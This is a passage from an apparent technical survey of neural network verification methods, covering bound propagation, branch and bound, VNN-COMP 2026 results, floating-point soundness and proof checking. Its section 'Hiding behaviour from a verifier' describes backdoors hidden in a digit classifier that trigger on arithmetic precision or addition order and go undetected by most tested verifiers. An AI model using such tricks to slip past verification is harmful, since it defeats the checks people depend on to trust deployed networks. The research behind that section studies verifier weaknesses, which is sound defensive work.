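Checking the constraint at the four corners of the input square is enough. The sum h₁ + h₂ is 2 at both corners with x₁ = 1 and 0 at both corners with x₁ = −1, so it equals x₁ + 1 at all four. Because the sum is convex in the inputs, it cannot exceed x₁ + 1 anywhere in the square. The constraint therefore proves that y is at most 2, which is its exact maximum.

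A worked example in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) shows the same effect on a slightly larger network, where the goal was to prove that the output is never negative. DeepPoly bounded the output between −0.15 and 40.1, which narrowly failed to prove this. Adding constraints on groups of units tightened the bounds to 0.1 and 26.1, which proved it.

Choosing the groups is difficult. A network with 1,000 unstable units has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, and finding the tightest joint constraints takes a lot of computation even for one group. The method in that example adds joint constraints only for selected units, in this case those with the widest ranges. It proved the property using fewer constraints than a version that treated every unstable unit.

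Joint constraints are not strictly necessary. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) keeps to one unit at a time but relates its output to the separate numbers that feed into it, where the triangle uses only their weighted sum z. On the toy network this gives

h₁ ≤ 1 + x₂
h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂

Adding these also gives y ≤ 2. So the barrier applies only to relaxations that use z alone, though the name "single-neuron" makes it sound broader.

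A more general device is the cutting plane, an extra inequality, such as the joint constraint above, that every real run satisfies but some impossible points violate. An earlier extension of CROWN took its cuts from general-purpose integer-programming solvers, which are too slow for large networks. In *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025) instead derive cuts from the structure of the verification problem. Splitting a problem into cases, covered in the next section, also gets past the barrier, because a ReLU known to be on or off needs no relaxation.

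### From AI2 to the tools of 2026

Work on networks began in earnest in 2018 with AI2. *Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains in Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (2026) describes this analyser as using zonotopes. DeepZ followed with better zonotope rules for activation functions. CROWN and DeepPoly then dropped the requirement that the upper and lower lines be parallel, which Salman and colleagues report gave better verification results. DeepPoly's developers also combined it with splitting to prove, for the first time, that a network's answer stayed the same when an image was rotated.

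Zonotopes are still used, now with added constraints. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes a domain that adds two linear constraints for each unstable ReLU. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) gives these constraints explicitly: the output must be at least 0 and at least as large as the input. On the toy network, they raise the lower limit from −1 to 0 but leave the upper limit at 3, because a zonotope with these two constraints allows each unit exactly the triangle described above. The constraints also make ranges harder to compute, and general-purpose solvers slow down as constraints accumulate. PyRAT therefore puts a multiplier on each constraint and searches for values that give tight bounds. Any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound, so the search can stop early.

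Duong, Le and Nguyen presented CLAD, a constrained abstract domain, in 2026. The competition report by Ladner and colleagues lists it among the work behind the NeuralSAT tool, which proved 1,639 properties in that year's main track. NeuralSAT also splits problems into cases, so this total doesn't show how much CLAD contributed.

Other recent work tightens bounds by approximating activation functions more closely. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues, 2026) replaces each function with several line segments plus a bounded error, and chooses the segments by dynamic programming. On networks with 20 to 22,000 parameters, this consistently gave narrower output ranges than uniformly spaced segments, in about the same total time. *Fit-LRP* (2026) computes the last linear bound exactly and reports far fewer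 subproblems on safety properties of physical systems. Its exact step runs only on CPUs, which is a disadvantage because the leading tools rely on GPUs.

The largest recent gain in scale came from removing repeated work. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues observe that a network's architecture often determines which coefficients in a linear bound can be nonzero, whatever the weights are. Their tool, Scepter, works out this pattern once and generates a program for that architecture. It completed DeepPoly on the standard image classifiers ResNet50 (2.94 million neurons) and VGG-16 (13.6 million). No competing DeepPoly implementation completed a network with more than about 968,000 neurons. Scepter was also 5.7 times faster than auto_LiRPA, the library that alpha-beta-CROWN uses. When each tool computed the bounds in the same splitting procedure, with a limit of 25 seconds per problem, Scepter proved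 68 properties on which auto_LiRPA ran out of time.

Scepter computes the same bounds as the general program it replaces, apart from rounding, so it improves only speed and memory use. A completed analysis of VGG-16 gives a range for the network's outputs, but that range may still be too wide to prove anything useful.

SuperSimple, an entry in the 2026 competition, directly tested how many properties bounds can prove by themselves. It looks for a counterexample with a standard attack, then tries CROWN, then CROWN with optimised slopes, and then stops. It proved 544 properties in the main track, against 1,982 for alpha-beta-CROWN. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SuperSimple, because it ran without a graphics processor and its results were counted on only 17 of the 24 benchmarks. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from alpha-beta-CROWN's use of splitting.

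## Proving or refuting a property by exhaustive search

CROWN and DeepPoly prove that the toy network's output is at most 3, which leaves open whether it is at most 2.5. A complete verifier decides such questions by dividing the problem into cases until each is simple enough to solve.

### Linear regions and the number of cases

A ReLU switches between off and on where its input is zero. In the toy network this happens along the lines x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ − x₂ = 0, which are the diagonals of the square of allowed inputs. They cut the square into four triangles, one for each of the earlier linear formulas for y:

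| Triangle | First unit | Second unit | y | Largest value of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | On | On | 2x₁ | 2 |
| Top | On | Off | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| Bottom | Off | On | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| Left | Off | Off | 0 | 0 |

Maximizing a linear function over a region with flat sides is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Deeper networks also have flat-sided regions, so in principle we could decide a property by solving one linear program per region.

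Even 300 ReLUs have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of on and off, though many never occur. With two inputs and a single layer of 300 ReLUs, for example, the lines where the ReLUs switch on or off cut the plane into at most 45,151 pieces, each with one combination. But that maximum rises steeply with the number of inputs, and an image has thousands.

*Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that the problem is NP-complete for properties made of linear constraints on the inputs and outputs. Given the right combination of on and off units, a single linear program can confirm that it contains a counterexample. But finding that combination is at least as hard as any other problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and every known algorithm for NP-complete problems takes exponential time in the worst case.

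A benchmark called SAT ReLU, which Ladner and colleagues describe, makes this concrete by turning logic puzzles into networks. To solve a puzzle, one must choose true or false for each variable so that every clause, such as "a or not b or c", is true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit

ReLU(b − a − c)

outputs 1 when that clause is false and 0 otherwise. A network's inputs could also take meaningless values between 0 and 1, but the expression

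ReLU(a) − 2 ReLU(a − 1/2)

is positive for all of those and zero at 0 and 1. So one unit per clause and two per variable are enough to build a network that has a "counterexample" exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would be fast on every puzzle too.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and typical networks may be much easier. Even on these puzzles, which have up to 100 variables, four tools solved all 100 instances in 2026.

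### Satisfiability modulo theories

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver searches for values that make a logical formula true when the formula contains statements from some theory, here linear arithmetic. A ReLU with input z and output h is encoded as two cases, either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z < 0 and h = 0. The solver picks a case for each ReLU and then runs the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs, to check whether the resulting constraints have a solution. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that this approach does not scale, because the solver may call simplex for every combination of cases.

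In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues introduced a way to postpone these choices. Their solver first solves only the linear part of the problem, ignoring the link between each ReLU's input and output. It then repairs the units whose outputs are wrong.

On the toy network, the solver looks for inputs that give h₁ + h₂ > 2.5, where each unit's output lies in [0, 2]. Simplex might return x₁ = x₂ = 1, h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0.6. The first unit is correct, but the second has input 0 and should output 0. Setting h₂ to 0 makes the sum too small. Lowering x₂ to 0.4 gives the second unit the right input, but the first unit's input is then 1.4 while its output is still 2. No counterexample exists, so these repairs can't succeed, and the solver eventually has to split a unit into its on and off cases.

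Often it can avoid this. If the requirement had been y at most 5, the linear part alone would have had no solution, since two numbers of at most 2 cannot add up to more than 5. When a counterexample exists, a few repairs may be enough to find it.

Marabou, the verifier that Vehicle uses, is Reluplex's successor. It can output proofs, and Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built an independent checker for them.

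### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a unit's input z lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. One extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities describe the ReLU exactly:

h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ u·a
h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force h to equal z. If a = 0, the first and third force h to be 0. A solver can maximise y subject to these constraints. For the toy network it returns 2, which proves the requirement and gives the exact margin of 0.5.

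The solver starts by letting a take any value between 0 and 1. For a toy unit, the last two inequalities become h ≤ 2a and h ≤ z + 2(1 − a). h can be largest when a = (z + 2)/4, where both give h ≤ (z + 2)/2. This is the upper line from linear relaxation, so the solver's first bound on y is again 3. To improve it, the solver fixes the extra variables at 0 or 1, a few at a time. Tight values of l and u improve the first bound and shorten the search, so alpha-beta-CROWN, which uses this encoding for smaller networks, first computes tight ranges by bound propagation.

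### Branch and bound

Mixed-integer solvers use branch and bound, splitting a problem into cases and bounding each one until every case is settled. Specialised verifiers do the same with the much faster bounds from program analysis. If the bound for a case proves the property, they close the case. Otherwise they choose an unstable unit and split the case in two, one with the unit on and one with it off. The search stops early if it finds a real counterexample.

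This is enough to finish the toy proof. We split first on the sign of x₁ + x₂:

- If x₁ + x₂ is negative, the first unit outputs 0, so y = h₂, which is at most 2. This case is closed.
- Otherwise h₁ = x₁ + x₂, and the upper line for h₂ gives y ≤ x₁ + x₂ + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2. The right-hand side is 3 when x₁ = x₂ = 1, so this case needs another split, on x₁ − x₂.
  - If x₁ − x₂ is negative, then y = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2.
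  - Otherwise y = 2x₁, which is also at most 2.

The requirement therefore holds everywhere. The proof took three cases instead of four because one bound covered both triangles where the first unit is off. In a large network, an early bound can settle a case containing an enormous number of regions, and the method is practical only when this happens often.

NeuralSAT adds a technique from SMT solvers called conflict-driven clause learning. When it finds that some combination of signs rules out a counterexample, it records the combination and skips later cases that contain it. Splitting the input ranges can work better than splitting on units when a network has few inputs. PyRAT splits input ranges for small problems and splits on units in larger ReLU networks.

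### Aircraft collision avoidance

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on an early prototype of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system. The prototype consisted of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, about ten times the size of the networks that earlier methods could analyse. The team reported proofs of several properties. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished.

The annual competition for verifiers uses the ten original ACAS Xu properties. It checks four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 cases. In 2026, alpha-beta-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck each decided all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per case. The property holds in 139 cases and fails in 47. Each failure comes with a specific encounter between two aircraft, described by five numbers, in which the network violates the property. The 2017 study by Katz and colleagues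 did not check all of these cases, so the 47 failures are not a count of the faults it found.

### Putting the splits into fast bound propagation

The "beta" in alpha-beta-CROWN refers to how it handles splits. In its last step, CROWN uses a simple formula to find the largest or smallest value of a linear expression over a box of inputs. A split such as x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 cuts the box diagonally, so the formula no longer gives the best bound. A linear-program solver could handle the new shape, but running one for many thousands of cases would be slow.

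Alpha-beta-CROWN instead adds the split to the expression, with a multiplier β. Take the case where the first toy unit is on and the second is off, so that y = x₁ + x₂, and suppose we want to prove that y is not negative. Over the whole square, x₁ + x₂ can be as low as −2. But in this case x₁ + x₂ is at least 0, so subtracting a non-negative multiple of it can only lower the expression:

y ≥ x₁ + x₂ − β(x₁ + x₂), for any β ≥ 0

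With β = 1, the right-hand side is 0 over the whole square, which proves the property. Every non-negative β gives a valid bound, so the program can tune the multipliers and the slopes together by gradient ascent. All cases require the same matrix operations on different numbers, so a GPU can process large batches of them at once.

The 2025 version added a step called Clip-and-Verify. According to Kaulen and colleagues, it removes parts of a case that cannot contain a counterexample and tightens the ranges inside the network. On the toy network, clipping makes splitting on units unnecessary. The earlier bound y ≤ x₁ + 2 proves the requirement wherever x₁ is at most 0.5, so only x₁ between 0.5 and 1 remains to be checked. There, each unit's input lies in [−0.5, 2] and its upper line is 0.8z + 0.4. Adding the two lines gives y ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8, which is at most 2.4. The tool's developers report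 that clipping more than halved both problem size and running time on one control problem.

### The 2026 competition

Eleven teams entered 13 tools in VNN-COMP 2026. Each "instance" consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The main track had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks. The tools ran on rented machines of equal cost.

A tool gets 10 points for proving a true property or finding a valid counterexample, nothing for running out of time or answering "unknown", and −150 points for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if more than about 94 per cent of its guesses are right. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100 and the others score in proportion, so the highest possible total is 2,400.

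| Rank | Tool | Score | Proved | Refuted | Solved | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alpha-beta-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 1,991 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1,776 | 1 |
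| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 2,048 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 1,677 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 1,558 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 1,378 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 559 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 254 | 955 |

The "wrong" column counts both false proofs and claimed violations that lacked a valid counterexample. Agate's developer blames its wrong answers on a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid. Of NeuralSAT's 94 wrong answers, 86 came from one benchmark of sentence classifiers and reduced its score there to zero. If wrong answers had carried no penalty, NeuralSAT would have finished ahead of PyRAT.

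The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. When tools give conflicting results, they run the network on the claimed counterexample to check whether it is real. A false proof is therefore penalised only if another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox relies on sampling and optimisation, and its developer calls its positive verdicts "high-confidence but unsound", yet it received credit for 204 proofs. ACT claimed to have proved all 200 properties in a benchmark of small vision transformers, where no other tool claimed more than 123. Those claims may be correct, but the benchmark's designers had removed most instances with counterexamples and warn that it may not expose unsound tools.

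Other benchmarks are better at exposing false proofs. The answers to the SAT ReLU puzzles are known in advance, and SoundnessBench contains hidden counterexamples that are hard to find with standard attacks. Alpha-beta-CROWN's only wrong answer was on SoundnessBench, which its own team had proposed. The organisers' long-term goal is to require tools to produce proofs for the properties they report as verified.

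### An AI-written verifier in second place

Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University describe Vibecheck as "vibe-coded", meaning an AI model wrote the code from instructions in ordinary language. They built it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, mostly using Opus 4.8. Vibecheck finished only 65.4 points behind alpha-beta-CROWN, which builds on research going back to 2018. Nnenum, an older tool from the same group, came eleventh, but it ran without a GPU and on about half as many benchmarks.

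This is good evidence that specialists with an AI assistant can now build a competitive verifier quickly. It is little evidence of what a newcomer could do, because Bak knew the field and the test problems very well. The VNN-COMP website lists him as one of the competition's two general chairs, and he proposed or co-proposed three of the main-track benchmarks. The result also doesn't show that the AI invented better algorithms. Vibecheck combines bound propagation, zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and other established methods, and its developers claim novelty only for its GPU branch-and-bound solver, which they call "maybe new".

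The organisers could check Vibecheck's 1,161 counterexamples by running the networks, but its 1,947 proofs depend on the code being correct. The lack of wrong answers is encouraging evidence that Vibecheck is sound, especially as it solved all the SAT ReLU puzzles and 53 of the 60 SoundnessBench instances. But a bug that appears only on other kinds of network could have gone unnoticed.

### How far the methods scale

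One benchmark uses VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. Some properties allow only one pixel to change, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. Ladner and colleagues do not state how much each value may change, so the result does not establish that the network withstands changes of any particular size. The sample is also small, since it covers only 18 properties of one network.

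The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. If the allowed changes to the input are small enough, most units stay on or stay off, and the verifier has to split only the few unstable units, which can switch, into on and off cases. A benchmark called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more unstable units, which makes the same property harder to verify.

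Even the best tool can fail to prove or refute properties of networks much smaller than VGG-16. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers to be easy to verify and ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 properties of each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000. The highest timeout rate was 14.3 per cent, for a network trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range. For two networks trained to withstand changes four times as large, the rate was about 1.3 per cent. Training for larger changes probably produced networks with tighter bounds, but their accuracy on unaltered images was about 57 per cent, compared with about 84 per cent for the networks trained for smaller changes.

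Memory is another limit. In *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Duong and colleagues address it by dividing the verification of a network into smaller subproblems. They compute assumptions that connect the subproblems, much like the contracts between the parts of the car, and refine those that are too loose. Of 140 properties across seven networks, their method verified nearly seven times as many as the leading verifiers did.

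## Checking the code and arithmetic that run the network

Most of the verifiers in the previous sections prove properties of a network that computes with real numbers. A deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, so the computer has to round the result of almost every operation. The usual 32-bit format, called single precision, has 24 significant binary digits. It can represent 16,777,216, which is 2²⁴, but not 16,777,217. This means that the order of a three-term sum can change its result:

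(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0
(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

In the first line, the sum in brackets rounds back down to 16,777,216 and the 1 disappears. The 64-bit format, double precision, gives 1 both ways here but has the same problem at 2⁵³. A unit in a network may add hundreds of terms, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs the network processes at once.

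### Hiding behaviour from a verifier

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output that real-number arithmetic would give, and practically sound if its bounds contain every output that the deployed network can produce. They know of no verifier that is practically sound when the order of additions can vary.

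Many tools allow for rounding in their own calculations by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. But this ensures only that the range contains the real-number result, and the deployed network's result can fall outside it. For example, if a tool computes 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ from left to right in single precision, every step is exact, so its range is just the number 2. If the deployed network computes 2²⁴ + 1 + 1 − 2²⁴ instead, both 1s are lost to rounding and the result is 0.

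The researchers used sums like this to build backdoors into a network that classifies handwritten digits. They added a unit that detects the precision or the order of additions, and others that change the network's answers when that unit activates. The altered networks were 98.11 per cent accurate in some environments and 0.11 per cent accurate in others. One of them, running on a GPU with PyTorch, failed when it processed images one at a time but worked normally on batches of ten.

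They then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. All ten missed the backdoor that detects precision and the hardest of the three that detect order, but found the easiest of the three. MIPVerify, MN-BaB, GCP-CROWN and beta-CROWN missed the middle one. DeepPoly, DeepZ and two tools that build on them found it, which the researchers attribute to luck.

The hardest order backdoor never activated in the eight environments the researchers tried, so missing it matters only if some other system adds the terms in a rare order. The precision backdoor is more worrying because it works on ordinary systems. Both require an attacker who can edit the weights, which the National Science Foundation excluded from its call. Engineers who know the exact precision and order of operations can make bound propagation practically sound by following the same order. If the order varies, they would need to find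 the worst one, which Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard.

### Adding rounding error to a robustness proof

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined whether rounding also causes trouble without a backdoor. The method in question looks at the winning class's lead, meaning its score minus a competitor's score. If the lead can change by at most L times the change in the input, the competitor cannot overtake within a distance ε as long as

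lead(x) > Lε

A program can compute L once for each pair of classes and then check each input in milliseconds. Tobler and colleagues had already written a formally verified program for this check. It calculates with exact fractions, but its guarantee assumes that the network computes with real numbers.

Murray found false certificates from this program for all three image classifiers tested, but only at radii of about two millionths or less. At the usual radii, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search among images with ordinary pixel values found none. Murray then added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and cancelled the effect in the output layer. This makes almost no difference in real arithmetic, but in single precision, neighbouring numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so rounding errors become large compared with the scores. The altered network still had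 98.33 per cent accuracy, and the verified program certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but Murray refuted 24 of those certificates. The same change to a classifier of small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) produced 370 false certificates, 7.9 per cent of the total.

A larger L would not solve this. Rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the floating-point network has no Lipschitz constant. Murray keeps the L of the real-number network and subtracts a separate error term:

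lead(x) − Lε − (E_centre + E_ball) > 0

Here lead(x) is computed by the floating-point network. E_centre bounds the rounding error in the lead at x, and E_ball bounds it at every input within ε of x. The proof starts with the floating-point lead at x and moves to the lead in real arithmetic, which can be smaller by up to E_centre. It then moves to the real-arithmetic lead at a nearby input, which can be smaller by up to a further Lε. Finally, it moves to the floating-point lead at that input, which can be smaller by up to a further E_ball.

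Both error bounds build up layer by layer. If D is the largest possible deviation from the real-number network after a layer, then

D_k = α_k D_{k−1} + β_k, with D₀ = 0

where α_k is the most that layer k can magnify an earlier error and β_k is the new rounding error it adds. A separate check rules out numbers too large for the format. The bound holds for any order of additions, so it avoids the difficulty that Szász and colleagues identified, provided that the precision is known and the hardware follows the standard rules for rounding.

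The new check rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified in single precision.

| Network's task | Assuming real arithmetic | With the error term | With the error term and measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Clothing | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| Particle collisions | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
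| Small colour photographs | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision to measure its actual values, which are usually smaller than the worst case. The error term makes little difference except on the photographs. The method certifies nothing at 16-bit precision, a serious limitation because specialised AI hardware is often designed for short formats.

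DeepPoly can also account for the network's rounding, but its single-precision GPU version certified almost nothing on four of the five image classifiers in Murray's comparison.

### Verifying the program itself

Software verifiers analyse source code, including the exact effect of each rounding step, so they can find faults that would not occur in exact arithmetic. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x increases. But in single precision it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286, because adding 1 to the larger input rounds the denominator up.

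In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight such tools on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a benchmark of 912 tasks in C. The tasks range from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each task has an expected answer, and each tool had 900 seconds of processor time per task.

| Tool | Right | Wrong | Undecided |
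|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

On average the tools were right on 11 per cent of tasks and wrong on 3 per cent. The wrong answers from CBMC, Pinaka and UAutomizer were false alarms. PeSCo's wrong answers were more dangerous because it declared ten faulty programs safe.

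Many of the false alarms involved functions such as the exponential, whose exact rounding the C language does not specify. When Manino and colleagues supplied code for these functions, CBMC and Pinaka made far fewer mistakes. CPAChecker and PeSCo gave more answers than before, but most of them were wrong.

Size was the other obstacle. The average tool solved 42 per cent of tasks on single layers, but less than 10 per cent in every category of tasks on whole networks. ESBMC solved all the logic puzzles with 5 variables and four of those with 8, but none of the larger ones. The neural network verifiers in the 2026 competition solved similar puzzles with up to 100 variables, although the problem they solved was easier and used real numbers.

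The benchmark has already exposed a serious bug in ESBMC, a fault in an unrelated algorithm that its developers discovered only after the first NeuroCodeBench appeared. Because of this fault, older versions gave up to 295 wrong answers on these tasks. (The study's authors all work on ESBMC, but they ran it without changes.) The 2025 version got 231 tasks right and 10 wrong, while the 2026 version got none wrong but only 114 right.

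Manino and colleagues also provide some evidence that the gap between real and floating-point arithmetic is usually small in practice. They took 208 properties that neural network verifiers had refuted and ran the counterexamples on C versions of the networks. The violation occurred again for 206 of them.

### Deciding whether a counterexample is real

The verification competition, VNN-COMP, faces the same problem when it checks counterexamples. It used to accept any that satisfied the query within a small tolerance, which amounted to checking a slightly different query. Suppose the property to be proved is that the toy network's output y is at most 2, which is true. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs, a tool could submit x₁ = 1.0001 and x₂ = 0, which gives y = 2.0002. The organisers could then have accepted both a proof of the property and a counterexample to it.

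Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 the organisers required inputs to satisfy the original limits exactly. The organisers ran each input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and checked the output. If the output came within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool still got full points, but the organisers did not use such near misses to penalise tools that claimed a proof.

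This remains a compromise. On the toy network, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 gives y = 2, which is within 0.0001 of a violation. One tool could earn full points for reporting this as a counterexample while another earned full points for proving the property. But without any tolerance, a tool could lose points for a genuine counterexample because ONNX Runtime rounds differently. Even the exact check depends on rounding in the reference program, so the result for a borderline case could change on a different machine.

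### Proofs that a second program can check

A "proved" verdict is only as reliable as the verifier that produced it. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer) notes that a verifier can have more than 20,000 lines of code. One remedy is for the verifier to output a proof that a much simpler program can check. Cordeiro and colleagues note that it is then enough to verify the checker, which is far easier than verifying the original tool.

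In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Isac, Barrett and colleagues extended the Marabou verifier to produce proofs of its results. The proof is a tree that follows the verifier's search. Each branching point splits a ReLU into its on and off cases, and each leaf shows that one case contains no counterexample.

The evidence at a leaf is usually a list of multipliers, one for each equation. Consider the case where both toy units are on, and suppose that y is at least 2.5. The equations are

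y − h₁ − h₂ = 0
h₁ − z₁ = 0
h₂ − z₂ = 0
z₁ − x₁ − x₂ = 0
z₂ − x₁ + x₂ = 0

Multiplying each equation by 1 and adding them gives y − 2x₁ = 0. But y is at least 2.5 and x₁ is at most 1, so the left side is at least 0.5, which is a contradiction. The checker can confirm this by multiplying, adding and comparing. By Farkas' lemma, suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

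Marabou may tighten the ranges of its variables thousands of times, so storing a separate proof for each step would take too much memory. Instead, it keeps one list of multipliers for each variable's current lower bound and another for its upper bound. Some tightening steps rely on the shape of the ReLU and need a separate lemma, which the checker compares with a list of permitted rules.

Isac and colleagues tested the method on 180 queries about the ACAS Xu networks. Marabou reported a proof for 113 of them, with more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker fully accepted the proofs for 97 queries and rejected 77 leaves in the others, probably because of rounding errors. A more precise solver, cvc5, then settled each of those leaves in under 20 seconds, confirming that all of Marabou's verdicts were right despite the errors in some of its proofs.

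Producing the proofs added 5.7 per cent to the running time on average, and checking them was usually much faster than solving the original query. However, the researchers had to switch off parts of Marabou that could not yet produce proofs, so the slowdown compared with the full tool may be greater.

Proof size is a bigger problem, because the number of leaves can grow exponentially with the number of units. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that even small networks may need a lot of memory. A method that always gives short proofs may not exist, and finding one would settle a major open problem in computer science. But many proofs contain unnecessary lemmas, which *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes. Its best algorithm made proofs 37 to 82 per cent smaller and cut checking time by 30 to 88 per cent.

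### What still has to be trusted

The checker can have bugs too. Marabou's original checker is an ordinary program, so *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) presents a version in Imandra, a programming language in which developers can also prove their code correct. The extra reliability tends to slow checking, so this version has several modes.

Formally verifying the whole certifier is practical when it is small, as with Tobler and colleagues' program. But arithmetic with exact fractions is slow. The calculations behind L took tens of hours for the network that classifies colour photographs. Murray did them in 19.5 seconds by using double precision and tracking the rounding error.

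Murray's theory is proved in the proof assistant Rocq, but the program that issues the certificates is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. Generative AI helped write both. This matters less for the theory, because Rocq checks each step of the proof, whoever wrote it, and a human reader can concentrate on the definitions, assumptions and theorem statements. The Python is not checked this way, although part of it exactly reproduced the verified program's results.

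Testing can catch some of the remaining bugs. The verifier ACT runs networks on sample inputs and checks that the results lie within the bounds it computed, since any result outside them would reveal a bug. Even so, ACT was among the tools that gave wrong answers in the 2026 competition.

None of these checks on the verifier covers the library or compiler that runs the deployed network. Marabou's proofs concern the network as computed with real numbers, so a network with a correct proof, checked by a correct checker, could still contain one of Szász and colleagues' backdoors. Murray's method covers floating-point arithmetic, but only if the software follows the standard rules. TensorFlow breaks them by replacing extremely small single-precision numbers with zero, so Murray had to run the networks with separate code that keeps these numbers.

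## Verifying networks that control physical systems

The proofs in the previous sections are mostly about a network on its own or the code that runs it. The simulated car in a crosswind was an exception, but its physics was so simple that a short calculation could relate the network's guarantee to whether the car stayed on the road. Most physical systems need more elaborate methods.

Engineers call the physical system the plant. Its state x, such as a car's position and speed, changes according to a differential equation

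x′ = f(x, u)

where x′ is the rate of change of x and u is the current command. The network reads the state at fixed intervals, for example every 0.1 seconds, and computes a command that stays in force until the next reading. The command changes the state, and the new state becomes the network's next input.

A property of the network alone limits which commands it gives in each state, but safety also depends on how the physical system responds to those commands. Suppose a network always commands full braking when a car is 45 metres from a stop sign and moving at 20 metres per second. If the car can decelerate at 5 metres per second squared, it stops in 40 metres. On a wet road, where it can decelerate at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 50 metres and passes the sign.

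In an aircraft example from *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), nine small networks advise a pilot every second whether to climb or descend, and the pilot chooses from a short list of accelerations that comply. In one test, the aircraft starts by descending at 22.5 feet per second. The analysis tools CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved that it avoids a near-collision over the next ten seconds if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration. With the same networks, both tools found a near-collision if the pilot always picks the worst acceleration.

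### One cycle of reachability analysis

A reachable set contains all the states a system can be in at a given time, from a given set of starting states. For most nonlinear plants nobody can compute it exactly, so tools compute an over-approximation. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, set out the method that CORA uses. Each control cycle has four steps:

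1. Bound the commands that the network can give for the states in the current set.
2. Combine these states and commands, and carry the combined set forward to the next reading with the commands held constant.
3. Check whether the set touches an unsafe state at any moment during the cycle, including between readings.
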